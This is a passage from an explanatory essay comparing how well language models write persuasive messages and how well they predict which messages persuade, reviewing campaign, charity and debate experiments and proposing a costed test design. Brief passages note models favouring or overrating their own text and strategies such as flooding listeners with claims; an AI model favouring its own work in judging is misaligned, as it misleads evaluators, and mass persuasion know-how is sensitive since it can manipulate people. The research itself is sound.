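| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2020, except presidential | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
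| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last column is closest to a campaign's choice between several advertisements for the same candidate. Two random draws from a bell curve differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so two advertisements from the same 2020 presidential experiment would typically differ by about 0.4 points.

Even an experiment can't reliably rank messages whose effects are that close together. On average, about 717 people saw each presidential advertisement. Suppose their ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for their earlier political views. Each measured effect then has a standard error of 0.56 points, which is larger than the spread of the true effects. A forecaster who knew every true effect would match the experiment's ranking on only about 67% of pairs.

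The differences were also hard to predict. Research assistants coded each advertisement for features that academics and campaign staff believe matter, such as its tone, messenger and use of facts. Hewitt and colleagues could test in 39 cases whether a feature mattered consistently across sets of elections, and it did in only one. Pushier advertisements raised a candidate's favourability more in both sets of 2020 races, but pushiness did not consistently matter for vote choice.

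The main features together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives the 39% figure, correcting the 32% in the article. Even features that explain 39% of the variation in one election are of limited use to a campaign if different features matter in the next.

One possible reason the two abilities differ is that an advertisement's effect depends on current events and on what the opponent has just said. A forecaster who has only the text lacks this information. A writer may need it less, since a competent advertisement usually persuades somewhat anyway.

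However, these differences are large relative to the average effect, even though they are small in absolute terms. The standard deviation is about half the average effect, so an advertisement one standard deviation above average is about three times as effective as one that far below it. Always picking the best of ten would raise the average effect by nearly 80%. In the researchers' simulations, a typical Senate campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on testing advertisements. The differences are therefore worth predicting, even if general theories of persuasion don't predict them. Small differences also can't explain the low accuracy on PersuasionBench, where one tweet in a pair often gets many times as many likes as the other.

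### Imitating persuasive text

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of existing text, including many fundraising letters, advertisements and speeches. A model can learn that an appeal often describes one child, names a sum of money and explains what it will buy, without working out how a reader will respond. Charities tend to reuse letters that raised money, so a model that copies the usual form may benefit from what the charities learned about their readers.

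In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) propose that models can generally produce expert-like work without a matching ability to understand it. If a person and a model write equally well, they expect the person to be noticeably better at understanding that kind of writing. This could be true even if the model judges writing well.

"The Generative AI Paradox" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as continuing a dialogue and summarising a document. On ten of the datasets, at least one model wrote better responses than people did but was worse at picking the correct response from a list. On seven, both models showed this pattern. When choosing a summary, GPT-4 was right 100% of the time if the wrong summaries were off-topic, but only 19% if they were wrong in subtle ways. People were accurate in both cases. Two appeals for the same cause are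 also alike in most respects, so a model might have similar trouble picking the more persuasive one.

None of the datasets tests persuasion, though, and the researchers suggest the way models are trained only as a possible cause. Jiang and colleagues provide some indirect support for this explanation. They found that the FLAN models, whose initial training had a different objective from next-word prediction, did gain from choosing. But those models may differ from the others in other ways that matter.

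*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model agrees with its own answers. In one example, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 to "what is 7+8?" and then labelled "7+8=15" false. The researchers varied the questions so that a model couldn't do well by always approving its own answer, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average.

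GPT-4 was consistent 94% of the time on rewriting a sentence in a given style, the task most like persuasion. For instance, after making a sentence more humorous, it nearly always picked its own version as the funnier one. So a model's writing and judging can agree even on a task with no single right answer. But the score measures only this agreement, so a model that simply favours its own text would also score highly, even if readers didn't find its version funnier.

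Some disagreement would arise even if a model's beliefs were perfectly consistent. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that a model asked for a noble gas is much more likely to write helium than oganesson, although it should accept both as correct. The probability of writing an answer depends on how common the answer is as well as on whether the model considers it correct. To correct for this, they compare the probability of writing an answer y when asked for a good one with the probability of writing it when asked for a bad one:

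odds that y is good ≈ P(y, when asked for a good answer) / P(y, when asked for a bad answer)

The exact version has a further factor, assumed to be close to 1. Suppose a model writes a familiar appeal with probability 0.01 when asked for a persuasive one and 0.0025 when asked for an unpersuasive one. For an unusual appeal, the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.000025. Both ratios are 4, so the model gives each appeal an 80% chance of being persuasive, yet it writes the familiar one 100 times as often. This is only a rough analogy, because the theory treats answers as right or wrong, while persuasiveness is a matter of degree.

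Training can reduce the inconsistency. Li and colleagues trained the model Alpaca-30B only on cases where its answers and judgements agreed, without telling it which were correct. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and both its answers and its judgements improved. Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to match their writing to their judgements. On instruction-following and coding tasks, this raised the correlation between the two by up to 27 percentage points compared with earlier methods, without making the judgements worse. So on these tasks, a good part of the gap comes from how developers train models and is not a fixed limit.

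A further objection to the paradox is that models that are good at a task also tend to be good at judging it, but this correlation doesn't rule out a gap between the two abilities within each model. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for factual knowledge and 0.90 for code. Yet if three models scored 60, 70 and 80 at writing and 51, 53 and 55 at judging, the correlation would be perfect even though each model was much worse at judging. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) makes the same distinction between how models rank and whether a single model is consistent with itself.

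*Do Before You Judge* (2025) sets out a way to check whether a model that can answer a given question is also better at judging another model's answer to it. Persuasion has no answer key, which is one reason the results from maths and code may not carry over.

### Strategies that work on almost anyone

A persuader who gives people many relevant facts may not need to know which fact will convince whom. In the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The approach also worked on many kinds of listeners, with the AI significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of 49 subgroups. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, the AI was no longer measurably more persuasive than people.

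One possible reason is that a listener who hears more arguments is more likely to hear the one that appeals to them. Suppose each argument has an independent 10% chance of convincing a particular person. The chance that at least one of n arguments succeeds is

1 − 0.9^n

which is 27% for three arguments, 72% for twelve and 98% for 37. A persuader who could predict the right argument would need only one, but a fast writer can do without the prediction.

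Hackenburg and colleagues note that their data fit other explanations equally well. Each claim might persuade people a little on its own, or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. They also didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and they had only 13 group averages. The slower AI with shorter messages made about 12 claims per conversation but only tied with the coached debaters, who made between four and five, so this comparison fits the pattern poorly.

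If models persuade by using a general strategy, tailoring a message to the individual should add little. Argyle and colleagues tested this in two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the person's own reasons to change. The researchers expected each method to persuade better than the one before it.

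Most approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach and had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration. The researchers estimated that the experiments could detect differences of about 2 points. In the debating experiments, human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions also did no better than those who relied on facts.

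Other studies do find gains from tailoring. Tailored posts raised more money in the charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites several papers in which personalisation made messages more persuasive, and one by Hackenburg and Margetts that found no advantage over generic messages. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes another study that found only a modest gain from tailoring over a well-written generic message. The mixed results suggest that tailoring can help but that a model can persuade well without it.

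A small gain from tailoring has two possible explanations, and they have different implications for prediction. People may respond to the same arguments in much the same way, in which case there is little to predict about the individual. Or people may differ a lot and the model may be bad at guessing how. Suppose half of an audience moves 5 points after message A and 3 after message B, while the other half does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves people 4 points on average, and perfect tailoring would move them 5. If the model picks the right message for each person 60% of the time, it gets

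0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 points

The experiments by Argyle and colleagues could not have detected a gain of 0.2 points. Their tailored messages also made much the same core arguments as the generic ones, so the study tested presentation more than choice of argument.

Somebody still has to know which general strategy works. In the debating experiments, the researchers told the AI to provide information because earlier experiments had found this effective, but for petitions the same instruction had been one of the worst ways to get signatures. So the researchers had already done some of the predicting when they designed the prompt, using results from earlier participants.

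### Adjusting to replies

In a conversation, a model can try an argument, see the response and adjust. If someone says they oppose a tax because of its effect on small businesses, the model can address that concern without having predicted it. A forecaster who has to predict the outcome from a single text doesn't get this feedback.

In the *Science* study, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were more persuasive than the same models' written messages, but a conversation also gives a model more time and space to supply information. The debating experiments suggest that this matters, because seeing replies was not enough to produce the full effect. An AI limited to short, slow messages had about as many turns as the unrestricted AI (6.4 compared with 6.5), and so about as many replies to learn from, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive.

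The experiments by Argyle and colleagues are the main evidence against a large benefit from feedback, since their six-turn conversations did no better than one generic message. But they don't rule out a moderate benefit. In the *Science* study, the advantage of conversation was about half the effect of the written message. Half of a 2.5-to-4-point effect is between 1.3 and 2 points, close to the smallest difference these experiments could detect.

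Wei and colleagues gave a chatbot another kind of feedback, the listener's heart rate and pupil size during each turn. Listeners' attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a 7-point scale when it had these signals than when it didn't (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Listeners moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

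But the study was small, and when the researchers gave the chatbot the signals, they also told it to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It then asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68% of its replies compared with 92% otherwise. A more assertive style could have produced the result even if the signals were useless.

To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to compare a responsive conversation with one that contains the same amount of information but ignores the listener's replies. None of these experiments made this comparison. In any case, feedback can't explain the gap on PersuasionBench, where models rewrite single tweets and never see a follower's response.

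### When prediction is better than writing

The simplest reason a model might predict well but write badly is that it refuses some writing requests. A model that refuses to write anti-vaccine posts may still rank them well. Suppose a model's messages move people 5 points when it complies, but it refuses 60% of requests. If refusals count as zero, its average is only 2 points, even though its forecasts are unaffected. Refusals could also lower a model's prediction score if it declines to say which of two harmful messages would work better. No study seems to have measured how much refusals contribute to the difference between the two abilities.

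The prompt can also make a model's writing less persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* notes that instructions to keep text short can have this effect. A model given a strict word limit might therefore look like a weak writer even if it could write persuasively with more room.

Prompts can also understate a model's predictive ability. Labruna and colleagues asked models to score arguments on six persuasion strategies, then combined the scores with either a simple average or a small neural network. The model that did worst with the average did best with the network, so its scores evidently contained useful information that the average lost. But the network had learned from real outcomes, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone.

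A model may also recognise a good message that it would rarely write. In one task, Rodriguez and colleagues asked a model to turn a sentence into an email with at least ten placeholders, such as "[name]". The model was more likely to write a short email with too few placeholders than a longer one that followed the instruction, even though it judged the longer one to be correct. Similarly, a small model trained on tweets' likes predicted likes better than GPT-4o did but wrote worse tweets.

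A model may be better at judging persuasive messages than at writing them because a judge only has to compare existing texts, while a writer has to find a good one among countless possibilities. Letting the model choose among its own drafts can help, but only if at least one is good. If a model writes an excellent appeal once in every hundred attempts, a batch of ten drafts has about a 10% chance of including one, and a batch of 200 has about an 87% chance.

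## What would a fair test of both abilities look like?

In a fair test, models and human writers would each write messages, the same models and a panel of people would predict how persuasive each message would be, and a single audience would then read the messages. No published study seems to have done all of this. The version below uses short written messages and measures attitude change. Its numbers are examples, chosen to make the costs easy to work out.

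1. Researchers choose ten policy issues, a position on each, and an audience, such as American adults. They publish their plan for analysing the results.
2. Six models, a group of ordinary writers and a group of professional campaigners each produce two messages of about 200 words on every issue, which makes 160 messages.
3. Each model predicts how many points each message will move agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and so does a panel of people who wrote none of the messages. The researchers lock the predictions away.
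4. Participants rate their agreement with a position, read either a randomly chosen message or an unrelated text, and rate their agreement again. They repeat this for five of the issues.
5. The researchers calculate the treatment effect of each message and use these 160 effects to score both the writers and the predictors.

### Scoring both abilities in points

The writing score, V(π), is already in points. If a model's messages raise agreement by 5.0 points on average and the professionals' messages raise it by 4.2, the model leads by 0.8 points.

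Prediction can be scored in points too. For each pair of messages on the same issue, the score is the effect of the message the predictor preferred minus the average effect of the two. The average score across all pairs is what a charity would gain by letting the predictor choose between two appeals instead of tossing a coin. If a model scores 0.17 points and the professionals score 0.06, the model leads by 0.11 points.

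However, prediction has much less room for a large lead. If the true effects of messages on the same issue have a standard deviation of 1 point, even a perfect predictor gains only 0.56 points per choice. Researchers should therefore also report the correlation between predicted and measured effects, calculated within each issue so that knowing which issues are easy to persuade people on doesn't raise the score.

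Random error in the human data lowers this correlation, but on average it doesn't lower the gain in points. The predictor chose messages before the experiment, so it couldn't favour those that scored well by chance.

### What each safeguard prevents

New messages and locked predictions rule out memorised results, because there are no results to remember.

Unequal effort on prompts could make a model look better at one task than the other. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations depending on the strategy in the prompt. A researcher who tries thirty prompts for writing and one for prediction may conclude that the model writes better than it predicts. For every model, researchers should try the same number of prompts on each task and choose the best ones using earlier experiments with known treatment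 effects. Li and Ji found that how realistic the simulated answers look is a poor guide. Models should also be free to reason before they predict, which PersuasionBench's one-letter answers didn't allow.

Both tasks need human baselines, since a score of 60% could be poor or excellent depending on how well people do. Studies disagree about whether experts predict better than laypeople. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that in a study by Broockman and colleagues, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted the effects of campaign messages about equally badly. But *Politicizing mask-wearing*, which had 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages about masks, found that academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople. A panel should therefore include both experts and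 laypeople. Researchers should report the accuracy of a typical member and the accuracy of the panel's average prediction, which can be much higher.

Simple rules are another useful baseline. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analysed predictions by 640 professional behavioural scientists and found that they were no better than, and often worse than, rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". That rule can't rank messages, so a ranking test needs one that can, such as "the longer message wins". A model that doesn't beat the length rule has shown little understanding of persuasion.

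Readers shouldn't be told who wrote a message until the experiment is over. *LLM-Generated Ads* describes a study of pro-vaccination messages by GPT-3 in which labelling the source as AI or human changed how people received them. The predictors shouldn't be told either, although a model may still recognise its own style.

The people and the models should also write to the same length and in the same format. Otherwise a writer could win by writing more, as the AI seems to have done against the debaters, or by holding a conversation instead of sending a single message. But a length limit removes an advantage that models have in ordinary use, so a second set of messages with no limit would be worth testing if there is money for it. Researchers should report refusals separately for both tasks instead of counting them as zeros.

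The design can also show whether a model misjudges its own messages. Suppose a model predicts an average effect of 6 points for its own messages and 4.5 for everyone else's, and the real averages are 4 and 3.5. It overestimates its own messages by 2 points and the rest by 1, a bias of 1 point towards its own work. If a model ranks its own messages badly, they may all be about equally persuasive, in which case the other predictors should have trouble ranking them too. If the other predictors rank them well, the model is misjudging its own writing.

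### The noise ceiling

The measured effect of a message is its true effect plus random error, which depends on who happened to read it. A predictor can't know this error in advance, so the error spreads out the measured effects without making them any more predictable. The correlation shrinks as a result:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

reliability = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of random error)

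If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and each measurement has a standard error of 0.75 points, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.75²) = 0.64. A perfect predictor would have an observed correlation of √0.64 = 0.80, which is the noise ceiling. A model with an observed correlation of 0.24 would have an estimated true correlation of 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30.

Reliability, here 0.64, is also the correlation to expect between two runs of the same experiment with different participants. A perfect predictor would correlate more strongly with the first run than a second run would, because the second run has random errors of its own. The ceiling for a predictor is therefore the square root of the reliability, which is 0.8. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares models with human ratings, takes the square root for the same reason.

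To estimate reliability, researchers can split the participants into two random halves, calculate every message's effect in each half, and correlate the two sets of effects. Each half has only half the participants, so they then adjust the correlation r with the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.47 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.64. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how people and models judge whether images are authentic, averages the result over many random splits. It also lowers the ceiling to allow for inconsistency between versions of the same model. A language model's predictions can also vary between attempts, but averaging several attempts reduces this variation.

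These estimates can be too low. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examined four estimation methods common in research that compares models with brain recordings, and found that they underestimate the true ceiling in different settings. If the estimated ceiling is too low, a model looks closer to perfect than it is, so researchers should also publish the uncorrected correlation.

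Noise may explain some of the mistakes in the study of campaign messages. The experiment collected 67,215 answers on 172 messages, including answers from people who saw no message, so there were fewer than 400 answers per message. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1 point, even a perfect predictor's rankings would have matched the experiment's results for at most about 71% of random pairs. The practitioners still did far worse than that, barely beating guessing.

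### How many readers are needed, and what they cost

Telling two similar messages apart takes a surprisingly large number of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a test at the 5% level, the number of readers needed for each message is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of answers / difference between messages)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and the messages differ by 1 point,

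n = 2 × 7.84 × 25² = 9,800

Asking people for their view before they read reduces this number, because researchers can then subtract much of the difference between people. If ratings before and after reading correlate at 0.8, the remaining standard deviation is 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points, and n falls to about 3,500. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared asking once with asking twice in six studies and found that asking twice made the results much more precise. It also found little or no bias, although some researchers worry that people will stick to their first answer.

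Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, recommends paying them at least $12 an hour and usually charges universities and charities a fee of 33.3% on top. If reading a message and answering the questions takes three minutes, each reading costs $0.60 plus the fee, or $0.80. Comparing two messages with 9,800 readers each would cost about $15,700, and giving all 160 messages that many readers would cost about $1.25 million.

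Researchers can test a predictor without a reliable answer about every pair. The table assumes that participants also give a rating before reading and that true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Readers per message | Noise ceiling | Pairs a perfect predictor would get right | Cost for 160 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.39 | 63% | $5,000 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 69% | $13,000 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 80% | $51,000 |
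| 3,500 | 0.97 | 92% | $450,000 |

With 400 readers per message, the experiment would have only about a 16% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two particular messages. But if a model's true correlation were 0.3, 160 messages together would estimate it with a margin of error of about 0.19. That is precise enough to show that the model predicts better than chance, but not to distinguish it from another model with a correlation of 0.4.

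Measuring the average effect compared with no message also requires people who read unrelated texts. Adding 1,600 of these readings per issue brings the total to 80,000, which would take 16,000 people reading five texts each and cost $64,000. Paying the writers and the human predictors would be extra.

Adding messages would improve the test more than adding readers. With 20 messages per writer and 400 readers per message, the difference between two writers' average effects has a margin of error of about 0.78 points. If each writer produced 40 messages and each message had 200 readers, the total number of readings would stay the same, but the margin would fall to 0.64 points. The margin for the predictor's correlation would also fall, from 0.19 to 0.16.

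These figures depend on how much the messages differ in their true effects. Hewitt and colleagues analysed campaign advertisements from the 2020 presidential race and found that the true effects had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. With so little variation, a ceiling of 0.80 would require about 4,400 viewers per advertisement, eleven times the earlier figure. A small pilot experiment would help researchers avoid choosing issues on which every message does equally well.

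### Which outcome to measure

Readers' ratings of how persuasive messages are would be a poor guide to which message works better, although they are simpler to collect because they don't require a control group. In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages. The message people rated as more persuasive was more effective in 58% of them, which was not significantly better than chance.

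Defenders of these ratings point out that people who rate a message highly also tend to be more persuaded by it. In 2007, Dillard, Weber and Vail found an average correlation of 0.41 across 40 cases. O'Keefe replies that a correlation between people can't show which message is better, because the people who rate a message highly can be the ones it persuades most even when the message with the higher average rating persuades less overall.

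| Reader | Rating out of 10 | Attitude change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A, first reader | 4 | 0 |
| A, second reader | 8 | 6 |
| B, first reader | 3 | 2 |
| B, second reader | 7 | 8 |

Across the four readers, ratings and attitude change have a correlation of 0.84. But anyone who chose the message with the higher average rating would choose A (6, compared with 5 for B), even though B changes attitudes more (5 points, compared with 3 for A).

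One reason for the mismatch may be that people find a message persuasive when they already agree with it, even though their opinions then have less room to change. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated a model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but the changes in their opinions followed a substantially different pattern.

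Choosing whether to measure attitudes or behaviour is harder. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared effects in 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If so, a test could ask about attitudes as an easier substitute for measuring donations or signatures. But in the petition experiments, effects on attitudes and on signing were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.05 and 0.18.

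The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. The petition experiments compared prompts for whole conversations. One had only 15 conditions and the other eight, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. The 317 studies cover a much wider range of messages, but an average across them could hide exceptions, such as the instruction to supply information.

The choice of outcome can decide whether a prediction was right. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues, 2025), 795 people predicted how news articles would affect readers who were sceptical about climate change. Supporters of climate action expected no change, and sceptics expected the articles to backfire. When 1,000 sceptics then took part in a randomised experiment, the articles raised their concern by more than 0.2 standard deviations but had no overall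 effect on their donations. The supporters' prediction of no change was wrong for concern but would have been about right for donations.

The protocol should therefore include a real decision, such as dividing a bonus with a charity, and collect separate predictions of it. But measuring behaviour precisely requires large samples. If about half of readers sign a petition, detecting a difference of 1 percentage point between two messages takes about 39,000 readers per message. So attitudes are the practical choice for ranking individual messages, while behaviour can show whether the ranking of writers stays the same when readers have to act.

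### Saving on participants with model predictions

A model's predictions can make a human experiment more precise without replacing it. The method, prediction-powered inference, uses real answers to correct the model's errors. In its simplest form, the estimate of an average answer is

average predicted answer in a large group + average of (real answer − predicted answer) in a random sample of that group

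Suppose a model predicts that 10,000 people would have an average agreement of 60 after reading a message. Researchers then show the message to a random 500 of them. The model predicted an average of 61 for these 500, but their real average is 55. The prediction was 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole group is 60 − 6 = 54. To get the treatment effect, the researchers make the same kind of estimate for people who read an unrelated text and subtract it from 54.

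The model's bias cancels because the 500 people are a random sample, so on average the model is wrong about them by the same amount as about everyone else. A simulated listener's biases, by contrast, remain in the result. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives several estimators of this kind for randomised experiments and shows that they are unbiased even in small samples.

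Inaccurate predictions can still add noise, so researchers give them less weight. With the best weight and a very large group, predictions reduce the number of real participants needed by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between predicted and real answers. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had a correlation of about 0.2, which would reduce the number by only 4%. A 20% reduction requires a correlation of about 0.45.

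*Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that doesn't need a separate large group. Several models predict how each participant would answer both with and without the treatment, and the real answers are used to correct these predictions. The method combines the results with a standard estimate that uses only human data, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. In large samples, it is never less precise than the standard estimate, however biased the models are. In tests on real experiments, it reduced the number of participants needed by up to 20%, but those tests used samples of only 75 people. With thousands of participants, a standard analysis can extract more information from the human data alone, so the models may help less.

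The saving would probably be small in this protocol too, because people's ratings before reading account for 64% of the variation in their later ratings, and the predictions can only help with the remaining 36%. If researchers do use predictions, they should come from a model that isn't being tested, so that no model can influence its own score.

### How existing tests compare

Several studies already include large parts of this protocol. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), for example, had 7,996 people each read four paragraphs by human or AI writers and one unrelated text, and measured their views before and after each one. The experiment used 800 paragraphs, so each had about 40 readers. That is enough to compare human and AI writing on average, but too few to rank individual paragraphs reliably.

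| Test | What it includes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| PersuasionBench | Writing and prediction with the same pairs of tweets | Effects on people, human predictions |
| Anthropic's 2024 experiment | Human and model arguments, real readers, judgements by models | Human predictions, a control group for the same topics |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters and canvassers | Strong human persuaders, random assignment, a test with limited length | Predictions |
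| Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature* | Model and human predictions of real treatment effects | Messages written by the models |
| Broockman and colleagues, campaign messages | Expert and lay predictions for 172 messages | Models as writers or predictors |
| Tohidi and colleagues | Predictions collected before a randomised experiment | Models, more than about 11 readers per article |
| *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* | Human and AI paragraphs, a control text | Predictions, enough readers per paragraph |

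The cheapest way to start would be to add predictions to an experiment that someone is already planning. Having six models predict the effects of 160 messages costs far less than recruiting thousands of readers, and the researchers only have to collect the predictions before the experiment begins.

Conversations need a slightly different test because no two are the same, so nobody can measure one conversation's average effect on many people. Predictors could instead forecast the average effect of each persuader or prompt. This test would need many more prompts than the eight in the second petition experiment, which are too few to measure a predictor's accuracy well.
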